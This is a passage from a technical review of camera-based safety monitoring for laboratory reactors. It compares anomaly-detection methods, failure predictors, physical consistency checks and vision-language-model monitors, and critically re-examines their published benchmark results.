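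The driving results justify trying this design on a reactor, but they don't provide an expected miss rate for one. A car passes new buildings all the time, so its familiar images vary widely and a small change is hard to pick out. A fixed reactor camera has the same background all day, which should make a new lamp or flask easier to detect but should also cause more false alarms about changes that don't matter, such as a bottle left on the bench. Road obstacles are also common in ordinary photographs, while thin foam behind curved glass is not. Grounding DINO detected all the images with synthetic drops on the lens but missed a third of those with real rain in the scene, so a splash on the camera window may be easier to detect than condensation inside the vessel.

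Pretrained encoders are fast enough for this use. On a data-centre graphics card, Grounding DINO's larger encoder processed 16 full-size images a second, and the smallest CLIP models processed about 63.

### PatchCore and the memory of normal patches

A small change, such as a thin layer of foam, can be hard to detect from one list of features for the whole image because it covers few pixels. Scratches and cracks on factory products can be hard to detect for the same reason. Factories also have few pictures of defects, so researchers in industrial *anomaly detection* train on normal products only and look for anything that differs. Roth and colleagues introduced PatchCore, one of the best-known methods, in 2022.

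PatchCore divides each normal image into a grid of small patches and uses a pretrained network to compute features for each patch. These features form the *memory*. *ShiftSplit-AD* (2026) uses the same kind of patch matching. Its 521 normal images, with 256 patches each, give a memory of 133,376 feature lists, each 384 numbers long. Comparing one new image with all of them would take about 13 billion multiplications, seven times as many as a ResNet-18 pass. PatchCore therefore keeps a smaller selection that still covers the variety of normal patches.

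The method measures the distance from each patch of a new image to its nearest neighbour in the memory. These distances, laid out on the grid, form a *heat map* of where the image looks abnormal. The largest distance becomes the score for the whole image, so one abnormal patch is enough to raise an alarm.

That distance doesn't measure danger. Suppose foam moves one patch's features 3 units in one direction, and the hood lamp's reflection moves another patch's features 3 units in a different direction. If the memory contains neither, both patches score 3, as would a crack in the glass that moved the features equally far. Adding pictures of harmless lamp reflections to the memory lowers the score only for similar reflections.

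A person can often tell from the heat map what has happened, since foam makes a band at the liquid surface and a lamp makes a streak on the glass. The image score alone doesn't show this. A laboratory could copy a test from *ShiftSplit-AD* that alters only the normal images and leaves the defect images unchanged. For the reactor, the laboratory would score calm runs under the new lamp and foaming runs under the old one against a memory of calm runs. If the calm runs score higher, the score is responding more to lamps than to foam.

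That is a fault in a factory, but not in an OOD detector if the monitor misses foam under that lamp.

### Changed lighting in MVTec AD 2

For years, researchers tested such methods mainly on MVTec AD, a set of product photographs on which the best scores now approach 100%. Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues (2025) introduced a harder successor in *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset*, with more than 8,000 images of eight types of product, including transparent and overlapping objects. Every method they tested averaged below 60% on AU-PRO, which measures how much of each defective region a method finds while limiting how many normal pixels it flags.

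The dataset is useful here because it separates lighting from everything else. According to MVTec, the company that published it, two of the test sets show the same scenes, one under the regular lighting and the other under varied lighting. Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues (2026), in *SuperADD*, list pixel-level F1 scores for both, with the regular lighting first:

| Method | All eight products | Vials | Cans |
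|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 3.7% / 3.4% | 2.3% / 2.2% | 0.3% / 0.1% |
| EfficientAD | 15.4% / 8.0% | 30.5% / 26.5% | 0.8% / 0.1% |
| SuperAD (2025) | 47.8% / 43.2% | 42.8% / 40.8% | 17.3% / 1.9% |
| ISVL (best in the 2025 challenge) | 53.8% / 51.4% | 44.0% / 42.1% | 17.0% / 9.2% |
| SuperADD (2026) | 57.4% / 54.4% | 64.4% / 63.5% | 11.6% / 0.4% |

PatchCore's score hardly changes with the lighting, but only because it was already close to zero. SuperADD has the best average in the comparison and loses just three points under varied lighting, but it scores almost nothing on the cans because the metal is shiny and the defects are very fine. The varied set mixes lighting from the training images with new lighting, so the loss under new lighting alone could be larger.

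SuperADD builds directly on PatchCore, so its improvements are easy to copy. It uses DINOv3, a newer and much larger encoder, and compares features from four of its layers. It also varies the brightness of the normal images by up to 20% before storing them. In an OOD detector, this last step affects safety as well as accuracy, because it makes a moderately brighter lamp count as familiar. The installer should copy this step only if the monitor still detects foam under the brighter lamp.

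Of these products, the vials are the most like laboratory glassware, and the 64% result is encouraging. But Roming and colleagues report that the method often misses absent parts, and they give an empty vial as an example. This is probably because each patch of an empty vial resembles some patch in the memory, such as the clear glass above the liquid in a full one. A reactor filled too high could go undetected for the same reason, because liquid and glass are both familiar and only their arrangement is new.

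Other methods lost more when the lighting changed. *SuperAD* (2025) reports that the AU-PRO of MSFlow, an anomaly detector that uses normalising flows, fell by 51.1%. Liang and Osorio Rivera (2026), in *Reproducing INP-Former*, retrained a method that reconstructs the normal appearance of an image and flags whatever it can't reproduce. Its AU-PRO fell from 34.5% to 28.5%. For whole images, where results are more relevant to an OOD alarm, its AUROC was 99.7% on the original MVTec AD but 63.4% on the public test images of MVTec AD 2, which cover every lighting condition. A default setting that had worked well on the older dataset also did worse than a simpler one on the new dataset. A near-perfect score on the original MVTec AD is therefore no reason to expect good performance on a reactor.

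### Changed items and poses in Kaputt

*Kaputt* (Höfer, Henning and colleagues, 2025) tests the opposite case, in which the lighting stays the same but the objects keep changing. Its 238,421 images show 48,376 retail items in Amazon's warehouses, each lying in a tray in whatever position it landed. For each item it inspects, a method gets at most three reference images, which may show another side of the item or different packaging.

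Among methods not trained on Kaputt's labelled images, the highest AUROC was 56.96%, from a model that answers in words. PatchCore reached 54.69%. At a threshold that flags 1% of intact items, it found 2.2% of the damaged ones, about twice as many as random guessing would. Its false alarms came mostly from differences in pose and product appearance. It missed some damaged items because their reference images also showed damage, although fewer than 1% of all reference images did.

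A network trained on many labelled examples of the damage reached 94.27%, so the damage was visible in the images. When only 1% of the training images showed damage, which is closer to what a laboratory would have, the same training method reached 74.4%. Replacing PatchCore's general encoder with one trained on the damaged items raised PatchCore's score only to 60.14%.

A jacketed reactor bolted in front of a camera is a far easier case because it has hundreds of reference images in one pose. Kaputt is a better guide to flasks placed by hand, or to a bench where the equipment changes every day. In those settings, a patch memory could raise so many false alarms about harmless rearrangements that people would stop responding.

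### Cropping to the vessel

Cropping the image to the vessel removes many of these harmless changes. *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) reports that replacing the backgrounds in MVTec AD with random textures lowered the performance of popular methods by 1.7 to 16 percentage points. Selecting the relevant region first reduced the drop.

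When the highest patch score decides the alarm, cropping also reduces false alarms because there are fewer patches to trigger one. If each of 1,024 patches has a 0.01% chance of a false flag, and the flags are independent, about 9.7% of normal images will contain at least one. With 256 patches, the share is 2.5%. Neighbouring patches tend to err together, so the real figures would be lower. Raising the threshold could achieve the same reduction, but the monitor would miss more faint foam.

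Cropping can also reduce misses, because the vessel keeps more of its detail. If the software shrinks a frame from 1,080 pixels high to 224 before encoding it, a foam layer 10 pixels deep shrinks to about 2. If the software first crops the frame to a vessel 400 pixels high, the layer keeps almost 6.

A detector that sees only a crop can't respond to anything outside it. Höfer and colleagues kept the full tray images partly because some spills were visible only on the tray. PatchCore did better on crops of the item, while the best trained network did better on the full tray. A tight crop of a reactor would exclude a puddle on the bench and perhaps foam in the vent line. A reasonable compromise is to score the crop and the full frame separately, with a less sensitive threshold for the full frame.

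With a fixed camera, a fixed rectangle is the safest crop. It fails only if something moves, and the printed target beside the vessel can show whether the camera has moved. Höfer and colleagues needed a network trained on 17,000 hand-drawn outlines to find their items. A similar network in a laboratory might fail on the new flask and give the detector a crop of the wrong thing. The crop also shouldn't be divided too finely. SuperADD processes each image in overlapping windows, which helped with most products but not with vials.

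### Separate references for each process stage

A detector with a single memory for the whole process accepts any image that would be normal at some stage. An empty vessel is normal before filling but may mean a leak an hour into the reaction. Crystals are expected during cooling but may block a pipe if they appear earlier. A detector with separate memories for filling, heating, reaction, cooling and emptying compares each image only with others from the same stage, so both events stand out. This might also catch the empty vial that SuperADD missed, if the software had a record that the vial should be full.

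This argument follows from how the memory works, but none of the benchmarks above tested it. Splitting the memory by stage also makes each memory smaller, and an uncommon stage, such as restarting after a power cut, may have images from only two or three runs. Almost any new run would then look unfamiliar. If the stage in the reactor log is wrong, the detector will compare, for example, a cooling mixture with images of a heating one, and will probably raise an alarm until the log is corrected. Stages change gradually, so for a few minutes around each change the software should score the image against both memories and use the smaller distance. Someone should also check the reference images for each stage, because in a small memory a single run with early crystals could make the next such run look normal.

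An alarm from a stage-specific memory needs its own label because the process can go wrong while the monitor is still reliable. For example, a leak might empty a vessel at a stage when it should be full. If the monitor's training images included empty vessels, it can probably still report correctly that this one contains no foam. An operator who receives an ordinary OOD alarm would start by checking the camera instead of looking for the leak.

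## Catch the objects and boundaries the monitor fails to see

A score for the whole image can show that a scene is unusual, but not that the monitor has missed something in it. Such misses are especially hard to notice with object detectors and segmentation models. If a detector misses a worker, it draws no box, so there is no confidence value to inspect and the output looks the same as for an empty room.

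A detector usually proposes about a thousand boxes per image and discards those below a confidence threshold. It may have proposed a low-confidence box around the overlooked worker and discarded it, or proposed no box there at all. A segmentation model labels every pixel, so it computes probabilities where the foam is. But if it has mistaken the foam for liquid, it may assign a high probability to "liquid" there, which gives no sign of the error.

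Three kinds of error need different remedies:

- **An unknown object reported as a known one.** The tanker-filling monitor has four classes and might label a forklift as a truck.
- **A known object missed.** Glare hides a worker, or the model finds no liquid surface, as happened with more than a third of the volumetric flasks in CTG 2.0.
- **A mask in the wrong place.** The model reports a liquid surface but outlines a lamp's reflection three centimetres above it. The confidence value can still be high, because it mostly reflects how sure the model is of the class.

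### Scores for the boxes that exist

When a detector labels a forklift as a truck, it still draws a box around it, and software can compute an OOD score for that box. *VOS* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) builds this scoring into the detector's training. It fits a bell-shaped distribution to the features of each class and samples artificial outliers from the low-probability edge. It then trains the detector to assign high energy to these outliers and low energy to real objects.

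FPR95 here, as in Keser and colleagues' work, is the share of unfamiliar boxes that the score misses. On one set of everyday photographs, VOS lowered it from 58.7% for ordinary energy to 51.3%, or 48.3% with a different feature network. *SAFE* (Wilson, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) cut it to 17.7% without retraining the detector. It collected the features inside each box from several layers and trained a small network to tell normal images from copies with slight, deliberately disruptive pixel changes.

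These figures leave out every object that the detector missed. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) showed how large that omission can be. A detector trained on road scenes drew no box in 59% of the images in one standard test set, and VOS training only reduced this to 54%. The methods tested found about 14% of the unknown objects that resembled the training classes. Of the least similar objects, most methods found about 3%, and feature-based methods found about 9%. A box score may therefore help with the forklift, but it can't help with an unfamiliar drum if the detector draws no box around it.

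### Predicting missed people

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, trained a second network to predict a detector's misses directly. The detector is a large YOLOv8, and they count only missed people. They label an image "unsafe" if the detector misses at least one person and "safe" otherwise. A person counts as found only if a box has a confidence of at least 0.5 and an IoU of at least 0.5 with that person, so a badly misplaced box is also a miss.

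The method, KGFP for short, compares two descriptions of the same image:

1. YOLOv8 supplies its internal features at three scales, for small, medium and large objects.
2. DINO, the general-purpose encoder, supplies 768 numbers that summarise the scene.
3. A trained network merges the three scales and adds information from DINO. Two small encoders then reduce the merged features and the DINO summary to 64 numbers each, a and b.
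4. The safety score is the cosine of the angle between them, s = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

Training pushes s up for safe images and down for unsafe ones, while YOLOv8 and DINO stay unchanged. Zimmermann and colleagues chose the angle so that meaningless input would produce a warning by default. Two random directions in 64 dimensions have a cosine of about 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√64 = 0.125, so the threshold of 0.843 is nearly seven standard deviations above that. This is a reasonable design choice, but it doesn't guarantee a warning, because an unfamiliar image may not produce random directions.

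They used 64,115 photographs of people from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. They trained on 90% of these and used the other 10% for validation and to set the threshold. They tested on another 2,693 photographs, and then on six sets of images with changed appearance: cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade figures, tattoos and bad weather. The threshold rejects 5% of the safe images in the validation set and stays the same in every test. The table gives the share of people that YOLOv8 found in the images each method accepted.

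| Method | Ordinary photographs | Bad weather | Sketches | Handmade figures | Average of the six changed sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every image | 64.3% | 66.1% | 24.9% | 31.5% | 29.1% |
| KGFP | 84.5% | 71.4% | 29.5% | 37.0% | 34.2% |
| Nearest neighbour | 65.1% | 68.3% | 32.7% | 38.5% | 32.8% |
| ViM | 65.5% | 67.3% | 34.1% | 34.5% | 32.4% |
| Classifier on DINO features | 69.1% | 65.2% | 26.3% | 33.1% | 30.0% |

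On ordinary photographs, KGFP separated safe from unsafe images with an AUROC of 0.929, compared with 0.543 for nearest-neighbour distance. This is strong evidence that unfamiliarity predicts misses poorly in familiar scenes. The comparison is uneven, though, because KGFP was trained on labelled misses, while the nearest-neighbour and ViM scores used only safe images. The classifier on DINO features is a fairer comparison because it had the same labels as KGFP.

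The angle contributes little. Replacing it with an ordinary classifier that used both sets of features gave 83.7% on ordinary photographs and the same 34.2% on the changed sets. Most of the gain seems to come from training on labelled misses with access to the detector's own features. The group didn't test such a classifier on YOLOv8's features alone, so it's unclear how much DINO adds. A laboratory could try that simpler version first.

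The paper's conclusion gives 85% recall for new kinds of image as well, but its table shows 34.2%. In the bad-weather images, the set closest to a change in plant conditions, YOLOv8 missed 28.6% of the people in images that KGFP accepted. KGFP responded to the changes to some extent (an average AUROC of 0.803), but a threshold set on ordinary photographs let far too many misses through.

Recall among accepted images may also rise because the method rejects crowds. If a detector misses each person independently with a probability of 10%, an image of one person is unsafe 10% of the time and an image of twenty people is unsafe 88% of the time. Rejecting crowded images would then look like skill at predicting misses, but it would be no use in a laboratory where two people work. Zimmermann and colleagues don't compare KGFP with a rule that only rejects crowds, or report the total share of images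 KGFP rejects.

They also acknowledge that running DINO beside the detector adds delay, which they suggest reducing by checking only some frames, and that the label "unsafe" doesn't show how many people the detector missed or where. The method covers only people, and a version for foam would need many labelled examples of missed foam. These should come from runs that the monitor did not train on, since it will probably miss less foam in its own training images.

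### Estimating the miss rate in the current conditions

*Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (Becker, Weiss and Hübner, 2026) presents DOBI, a method that estimates how often the detector misses people in conditions like the current ones. DOBI needs labelled images only during preparation. The developer alters labelled photographs with blur, noise, fog and so on, then runs the unchanged detector on them. For each condition and confidence threshold, the developer records the true-positive rate (recall), the false-positive rate, the number of false boxes per image and precision. A small network then learns to predict these measures at every threshold from the detector's features for a single unlabelled image.

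If the preparation covers separate conditions w, the ideal prediction is a weighted average of their curves:

B̂(τ) = Σ_w p(w | z) · B_w(τ)

Here τ is the confidence threshold, z is the features of the current image, and B_w(τ) is the performance measured in condition w. Suppose a detector finds 90% of people through a clean lens and 50% through a fogged one. If the features indicate a 25% chance that the lens is clean and a 75% chance that it is fogged, the estimated recall is 0.25 × 0.90 + 0.75 × 0.50 = 0.60.

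Becker and colleagues tested this with a small YOLOv10 detector on people in COCO photographs, both unaltered and with 17 kinds of artificial degradation. DOBI's precision–recall curves were off by 0.054 on average, compared with 0.128 for a single average curve used for every image. For pairs of degradations that never occurred together in training, a more detailed version of DOBI was off by 0.081 on average, compared with 0.204 for the single average curve.

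DOBI can do badly on a type of degradation that was missing from its training. When the group left out glass blur, DOBI's precision–recall error on it was 0.161, worse than the average curve's 0.099. DOBI still did better than the average curve when the group left out noise or fog. Glass blur is probably the closest of the three to condensation on a vessel, so a laboratory that never stages condensation for training should not trust DOBI's estimate when the glass fogs up.

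The group also used the estimates to adjust the confidence threshold. Averaged over the 18 conditions, this raised F1 from 0.641 to 0.660, close to the 0.662 possible with the best fixed threshold for each condition. Recall rose from 51.2% to 56.6%, but false boxes per image more than doubled, from 0.148 to 0.327. When the group instead set a limit of 0.1 false boxes per image, thresholds based on the uncorrected estimates exceeded it in about 10 of the 18 conditions. A safety margin chosen on labelled validation images prevented this in the test. On real road scenes, adjusting the threshold raised F1 by only about 0.005 for vehicles and 0.006 for people.

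An image can look unfamiliar without greatly reducing detection performance. An OOD detector might well flag oversaturated colours, yet at a fixed threshold they lowered F1 only from 0.862 to 0.849, while glass blur lowered it to 0.518. DOBI is designed to distinguish these cases by estimating performance. However, it estimates performance for a condition rather than an individual image, so an estimated recall of 60% doesn't show whether the current boxes miss anyone. It also gives no separate warning when the condition is unlike any in its training, so an installer would still need an OOD detector beside it.

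### Physical checks on the reactor

For a vessel, geometry and the reactor log allow further checks that need no training. The examples below are calculations for the one-litre reactor, not results from tests on reaction vessels.

**Liquid volume must match the amounts dosed.** In a reactor with an inner diameter of 10 cm, each centimetre of liquid depth holds π × 5² = 78.5 ml. After the pumps have added 550 ml, the surface should be 7.0 cm above the bottom, ignoring the bottom's rounded shape. If the monitor puts the surface at 9.5 cm, the vessel would have to contain 746 ml, which is 196 ml more than the logged amount. The check catches this discrepancy, which may mean that the model labelled 2.5 cm of foam as liquid.

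The tolerance has to allow for stirring, which pushes liquid up the wall, and for thermal expansion. Many organic solvents expand by roughly 0.1% per degree, so 550 ml grows by about 33 ml when heated by 60 degrees. A tolerance of 60 ml would hide a foam layer up to 8 mm deep. The check also misses foam of any depth that the model has labelled as empty space, because the liquid level is then correct. If a chemist adds solvent by hand without logging it, the check will raise a false alarm.

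**A sudden jump in a detected boundary is probably an error.** A pump that adds 50 ml a minute raises the liquid surface by about 0.1 mm a second. If the surface appears to rise 3 cm between two pictures taken a second apart, the mask has probably switched to something else, such as a reflection. Foam moves faster, so the limit on its movement between frames should come from staged runs. A sudden disappearance also counts as a jump. If the monitor loses a foam boundary just as someone switches on the hood lamp, the foam is probably still there.

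This check misses both foam that the model has never outlined and a mask that slowly follows a patch of sunlight up the glass. When a new value fails the check, the software should not simply keep the previous one, because a sudden rise may be real foam.

The nearest evidence for this check comes from simulated driving. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) tested a rule that a detector must find any nearby pedestrian with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. In 100 difficult scenarios, the detector failed 31 times and the rule caught 29 of the failures, including one where the detector lost a pedestrian in glare for 12 frames. In the other two, the detector labelled the pedestrian as a different object, such as a statue. The rule raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios. The detection rate is probably inflated, because Yang and Wang defined a failure as a breach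 of the requirement the rule checks.

Their rule needs a correct detection to start from. *TRIM* (2026) describes a method that may avoid this requirement by following a detector's internal activations over several frames. On driving data from laser scanners, it predicted missed objects better than a matching single-frame method.

Another sensor can strengthen the check. If glare hides the truck at the tanker-filling site but the electrical signal still shows that the tanker is grounded, the truck has almost certainly not left. The software could then raise an OOD alarm instead of recording a departure.

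**A foam or liquid detection must lie inside a detected vessel to count.** If a hand covers the lens, the model detects no vessel, so the software can report "no reading" and raise an OOD alarm instead of reporting "no foam". The rule also excludes a reflection on the hood window that the model has labelled as liquid, because it lies outside any vessel. The rule does not help when the model misses foam inside a correctly outlined vessel.

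This rule could suppress a correct alarm if applied too strictly. The model might outline the foam in an unfamiliar flask but miss the glass, and software that discards everything outside a known vessel would then discard the foam. When the model fails to detect a vessel, the monitor should add an OOD alarm and keep any hazard alarm.

A thin first layer of foam can pass all three checks if the model labels it as empty space from the start, because the volume matches, no boundary moves suddenly and the vessel is in view. A network trained on labelled misses, as in KGFP, might catch the foam, but only if the laboratory has staged enough runs in which the monitor missed such a layer.

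## Use a vision-language model as the monitor or as a second check

A *vision-language model* (VLM) takes an image and a question in ordinary language and answers in text. A laboratory can therefore ask it about a crust of floating solids without having photographed one, whereas a network that predicts missed foam has to learn from many staged misses.

Most VLMs have three parts. An image encoder, often a relative of CLIP, turns the picture into features. A small network converts these features into the form in which the language model receives words. The language model writes an answer from the picture and the question. Because the VLM has trained on huge numbers of pictures and texts, it can often connect a word such as "spill" with how spills look. Using a model with no training for the task is called *zero-shot* use. The answer is free text, so software has to turn it into an alarm, usually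 by requiring a YES or NO answer or by searching for keywords.

This flexibility makes it hard to check what the training images cover. The foam monitor's installer could count the runs that showed a dark suspension under the hood lamp. Most makers of large VLMs don't publish their training images, even if they publish the model, so nobody outside the company can make that count. An OOD detector for the VLM therefore needs substitute reference images, as it would for any monitor whose training images are unavailable.

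The wording of the question, or *prompt*, also becomes part of the monitor. If someone rewords it, the earlier test results no longer apply.

### Chemist Eye

*Chemist Eye* (Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Liverpool, gives the fullest account of a VLM monitoring a working laboratory. It describes a system with two types of station for a room with three mobile robots. One type has a colour and depth camera, a small computer and two loudspeakers. The other has an infrared camera and raises a fire alert above a set temperature (55 °C in the tests) without using the VLM.

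A YOLO detector finds the people in the colour images, and the depth camera gives their positions. A VLM then answers questions about lab coats and posture. The team used two models that run on local computers, LLaVA-7B and LLaVA-Phi3. If a coat is missing, the system stops the robots and plays a spoken warning. It messages staff if the person still has no coat after ten minutes. If someone appears to have collapsed, the system alerts other staff and asks the VLM where to send the robots so that they don't block the way.

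For the first two tests, the group took 400 images from recordings made in the laboratory, with people kneeling or crawling to imitate accidents. The same images gave very different results depending on the question:

| Question about the lab coat | LLaVA-7B accuracy | LLaVA-Phi3 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Is the person wearing a lab coat? (yes or no) | 67.5% | 74.0% |
| Is the person wearing a white lab coat? (yes or no) | 71.5% | 71.0% |
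| What is the person wearing? (keyword search) | 84.0% | 95.0% |
| All three questions | 83.0% | 97.5% |

Adding the word "white" helped one model and slightly hurt the other. For posture, LLaVA-Phi3's accuracy ranged from 50% to 97%, depending on the question. The 50% came from a yes-or-no question that listed six postures. For 93% of the images, the model answered that question in the wrong form or gave an unrelated answer.

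The keyword search can also report a lab coat when there isn't one. As the paper describes the rule, a coat counts as present if the answer contains "white", "coat" or "lab coat". An answer that mentions a white T-shirt would pass, and "no lab coat" might too.

The preprint, *Chemist Eye* (Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), reports 97% for hazard spotting, while the journal version reports 88% without mentioning the earlier figure. The most likely reason for the drop is that the journal version added a harder test, with 900 images of up to three people, some partly hidden. The 88% may be the average of the best total for posture (90.33%) and the best total for lab coats (86.07%), although the article doesn't show the calculation. The two versions also report identical results for the first lab-coat test but different test sizes. The preprint gives 2,000 images, while the journal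 version gives 400 for lab coats and posture together.

LLaVA-Phi3, the better model in the first test, failed to detect 23% of the missing lab coats in the harder one, compared with 14% for LLaVA-7B. The group had chosen the keywords after studying the models' answers, apparently to the same images, so the 97.5% score partly reflects how well the question was fitted to the test. An installer who tries several prompts should use some runs to choose one and other runs to measure its accuracy.

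For posture, the VLMs were better than a conventional pose detector at finding people on the floor (97–98% against 63%), because the detector struggled with partly hidden bodies. But the VLMs misjudged 17–25% of people standing normally, compared with 2% for the pose detector.

The 95% in both abstracts measures where the VLM sent the robots, not whether it detected a hazard. It comes from sets of ten trials in which software had removed the unsafe positions from the list of choices. Without a list, the models succeeded in only two to six trials out of ten, and sometimes sent robots towards the danger. Even with the safe list, LLaVA-Phi3 succeeded in only three out of ten trials in one set of accident trials and five out of ten in another. All the tests replayed recorded data. The group concludes that these models can't yet be trusted with autonomous safety decisions, but sees promise in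 using them to alert people.

### When more detail makes the answer worse

Like a patch memory, a VLM may need to know the current stage of a process to tell a normal image from a fault. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A VLM-based Method for Visual Anomaly Detection in Robotic Scientific Laboratories*, studied how much of this context a VLM needs. They collected 1,001 images, about half of them abnormal, from cameras on robot arms preparing silicone. The procedure has 15 stages and 20 monitoring points. They asked GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-72B whether anything was wrong, using four levels of prompt, each of which added to the one before:

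| Information added to the prompt | GPT-4o: false alarms | GPT-4o: missed | Qwen: false alarms | Qwen: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background of the experiment | 25.7% | 32.7% | 38.6% | 19.8% |
| Current step | 27.7% | 20.8% | 23.8% | 26.7% |
| What to check | 27.7% | 5.0% | 19.8% | 22.8% |
| What counts as normal and abnormal | 16.8% | 3.0% | 35.6% | 3.0% |

With only the background, GPT-4o and Qwen were both right 41.6% of the time, below the 50% expected from a coin toss. With the full prompt, GPT-4o was right 79.2% of the time and Qwen 61.4%.

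The actual false-alarm and miss rates are higher than these figures. The paper defines them as shares of the normal and abnormal images respectively, but in each row they add up to 100% with the accuracy, so they must be shares of all images. If half the images were normal, GPT-4o with the full prompt raised a false alarm on about a third of the normal ones, and Qwen on about 70%. All the percentages are multiples of 1/101, which suggests the scores come from about 101 images. GPT-4o's 3.0% would then be three misses among about fifty abnormal images, and with so few images the true miss rate could be as high as 15%.

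Qwen's last two rows show why accuracy alone is a poor way to choose a prompt. Adding a sentence that described normal and abnormal states raised accuracy by only four points, but it cut misses to about an eighth and nearly doubled false alarms. The effect was like lowering the alarm threshold, except that nobody could have predicted its size.

In one case, the extra detail made a correct answer wrong. A robot arm was about to pick up an empty, capped test tube. When the prompt said only what to check, the model correctly found nothing wrong. When the prompt also described the normal and abnormal states, the model took the orange cap as a sign that the tube was not empty and reported a fault. Its answer began "No, there is an anomaly", which software looking for a yes or no could easily interpret as the opposite.

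Lin and colleagues also tried the method in the working laboratory, but only on one bottle transfer, with one image before and one after. Both images were normal, so the trial didn't test whether the model would catch a fault there.

### Seeing a hazard and reasoning about it

A VLM can miss a hazard because it doesn't know that the situation is dangerous or because it doesn't make out what is in the picture. Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two causes in *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision–Language Models*. Their dataset, LabHazVision, has 1,207 synthetic images of 362 laboratory scenarios, 37.4% of them hazardous. For each scenario, GPT-5 wrote a *scene graph*, a list of objects, their states and their relations, such as "glass container, placed on, open shelf". An image generator then drew the scene from the list.

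The group gave seven models either the image alone or the written scene graph alone. The results below are for scene graphs without labels such as "flammable" that would reveal the danger.

| Model | Recall, image only | F1, image only | F1, scene graph only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86% | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85% | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 52% | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 0.62 | 0.94 |
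| Mistral Medium 3 | 44% | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 31% | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 0% | 0 | 0.54 |

(More than half of Llama's image-only answers were in an unusable format, and the scores leave them out.)

Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that the models can identify what is dangerous but have trouble extracting objects and their relations from images. That is probably right, but the gap between the scene-graph and image-only results exaggerates this difficulty. The scene graph names only the few objects that matter, so a model given the graph doesn't have to find them. The image-only prompt also told the models to report only definite, clearly visible failures, which may have made some of them report too few hazards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right in 94% of the scenes it called hazardous, but it missed more than half of the hazardous scenes.

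The Gemini scores are also probably too high, because the dataset kept only the generated images that Gemini 3 Pro had judged to match their descriptions. The model agreed with human judges on 63.2% of a sample and rejected 125 images that people considered correct, in some cases because it missed fine details. The test therefore contains fewer of the images that are hard for Gemini 3 Pro.

Asking a model to write its own scene graph before judging the image gave mixed results. Claude's recall rose from 47% to 68%, but the share of its hazard reports that were correct fell from 94% to 73%. Gemini's F1 hardly changed.

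The group also trained three small models to write a scene graph first and to focus on the relevant part of the picture, then tested them on 13 hazardous and 8 compliant real photographs from the web. Before training, each model found one of the 13 hazards. Afterwards, the best found seven and the other two found four each. None raised a false alarm, but with only eight compliant images, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 31%. The photographs mostly show one obvious violation close up, which should be easier than a ceiling camera's view of a busy room. The group reports no real-image results for Gemini or Claude, and these models' scores on the generated images don't show how well they would do on a laboratory camera.

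### Results on real laboratory images

In *LABSHIELD*, Sun, Chi and colleagues (2026) tested larger models on real scenes. They photographed 164 tasks at a workbench, a fume hood and a sink, using cameras on a robot's head, torso and wrists. The models answered multiple-choice questions, then listed the unsafe factors and rated the risk in a more open format. The last column below covers the tasks with moderate or high risk.

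| | Multiple choice correct | Unsafe factors found | Listed factors that were right | Serious risks underestimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained people | 92.0% | 84.8% | 89.6% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.1% | 67.5% | 44.3% | 22.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4% | 70.4% | 41.8% | 32.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 73.2% | 54.9% | 42.9% | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o | 73.2% | 33.1% | 34.0% | 28.6% |

GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet had the same multiple-choice score, but Claude found far more of the unsafe factors. A question such as "Which of these four hazards is present?" gives the model a list of hazards to look for, which a monitor watching a camera feed doesn't have. Gemini 3 Pro had the best accuracy on serious risks among the reported models, but still underestimated more than a fifth of them.

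The fourth column is the closest these studies come to measuring invented hazards. More than half of the unsafe factors that each model listed were absent from the experts' annotations. Some may be real hazards that the experts left out, but only about one in ten of the factors listed by people doing the same task were rejected. The "hallucination rate" in *Chemist Eye* instead measures answers that were unrelated or in the wrong format. In the harder test, that rate was zero for lab coats, but the models failed to detect 14–23% of the missing coats.

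The most relevant finding for a reaction monitor is that, according to attention maps, the models attended mostly to opaque, high-contrast objects and little to transparent containers. Higher image resolution helped with glassware and hazard symbols, and close-up views from the wrist cameras were more useful for fine details than distant views. Cropping to the vessel may therefore help a VLM, as it helps a patch memory.

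*BEAKER* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is more relevant to the reactor. Chemists and robotics specialists wrote all 1,000 questions without AI assistance. Sixty are about the state of the contents, such as the liquid phase, a precipitate or a change of colour, and another sixty are about safety and standard practice. The 28 models tested, which included general, scientific, chemical and robotic ones, could follow the rough course of an experiment on video but had difficulty with fine-grained states, apparatus and safety norms. Models specialised in chemistry did not consistently beat general ones, so a laboratory shouldn't choose a VLM for its chemical knowledge alone.

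Sixty questions give only a rough ranking. If a model answers 70% of them correctly, the 95% margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way. Many of the models in these studies already have successors, which may well do better, but the installer would have to test the exact version going into service.

### Does the model abstain when it can't tell?

A VLM monitor that answered "I can't tell" to unfamiliar images would do part of the OOD detector's job, but these studies offer little evidence that VLMs do this. *Chemist Eye* and LabHazVision sort every scene into one of two classes. *LabShield* requires models to refuse dangerous instructions, but a model that recognises danger may still fail to recognise when an image is too poor to judge.

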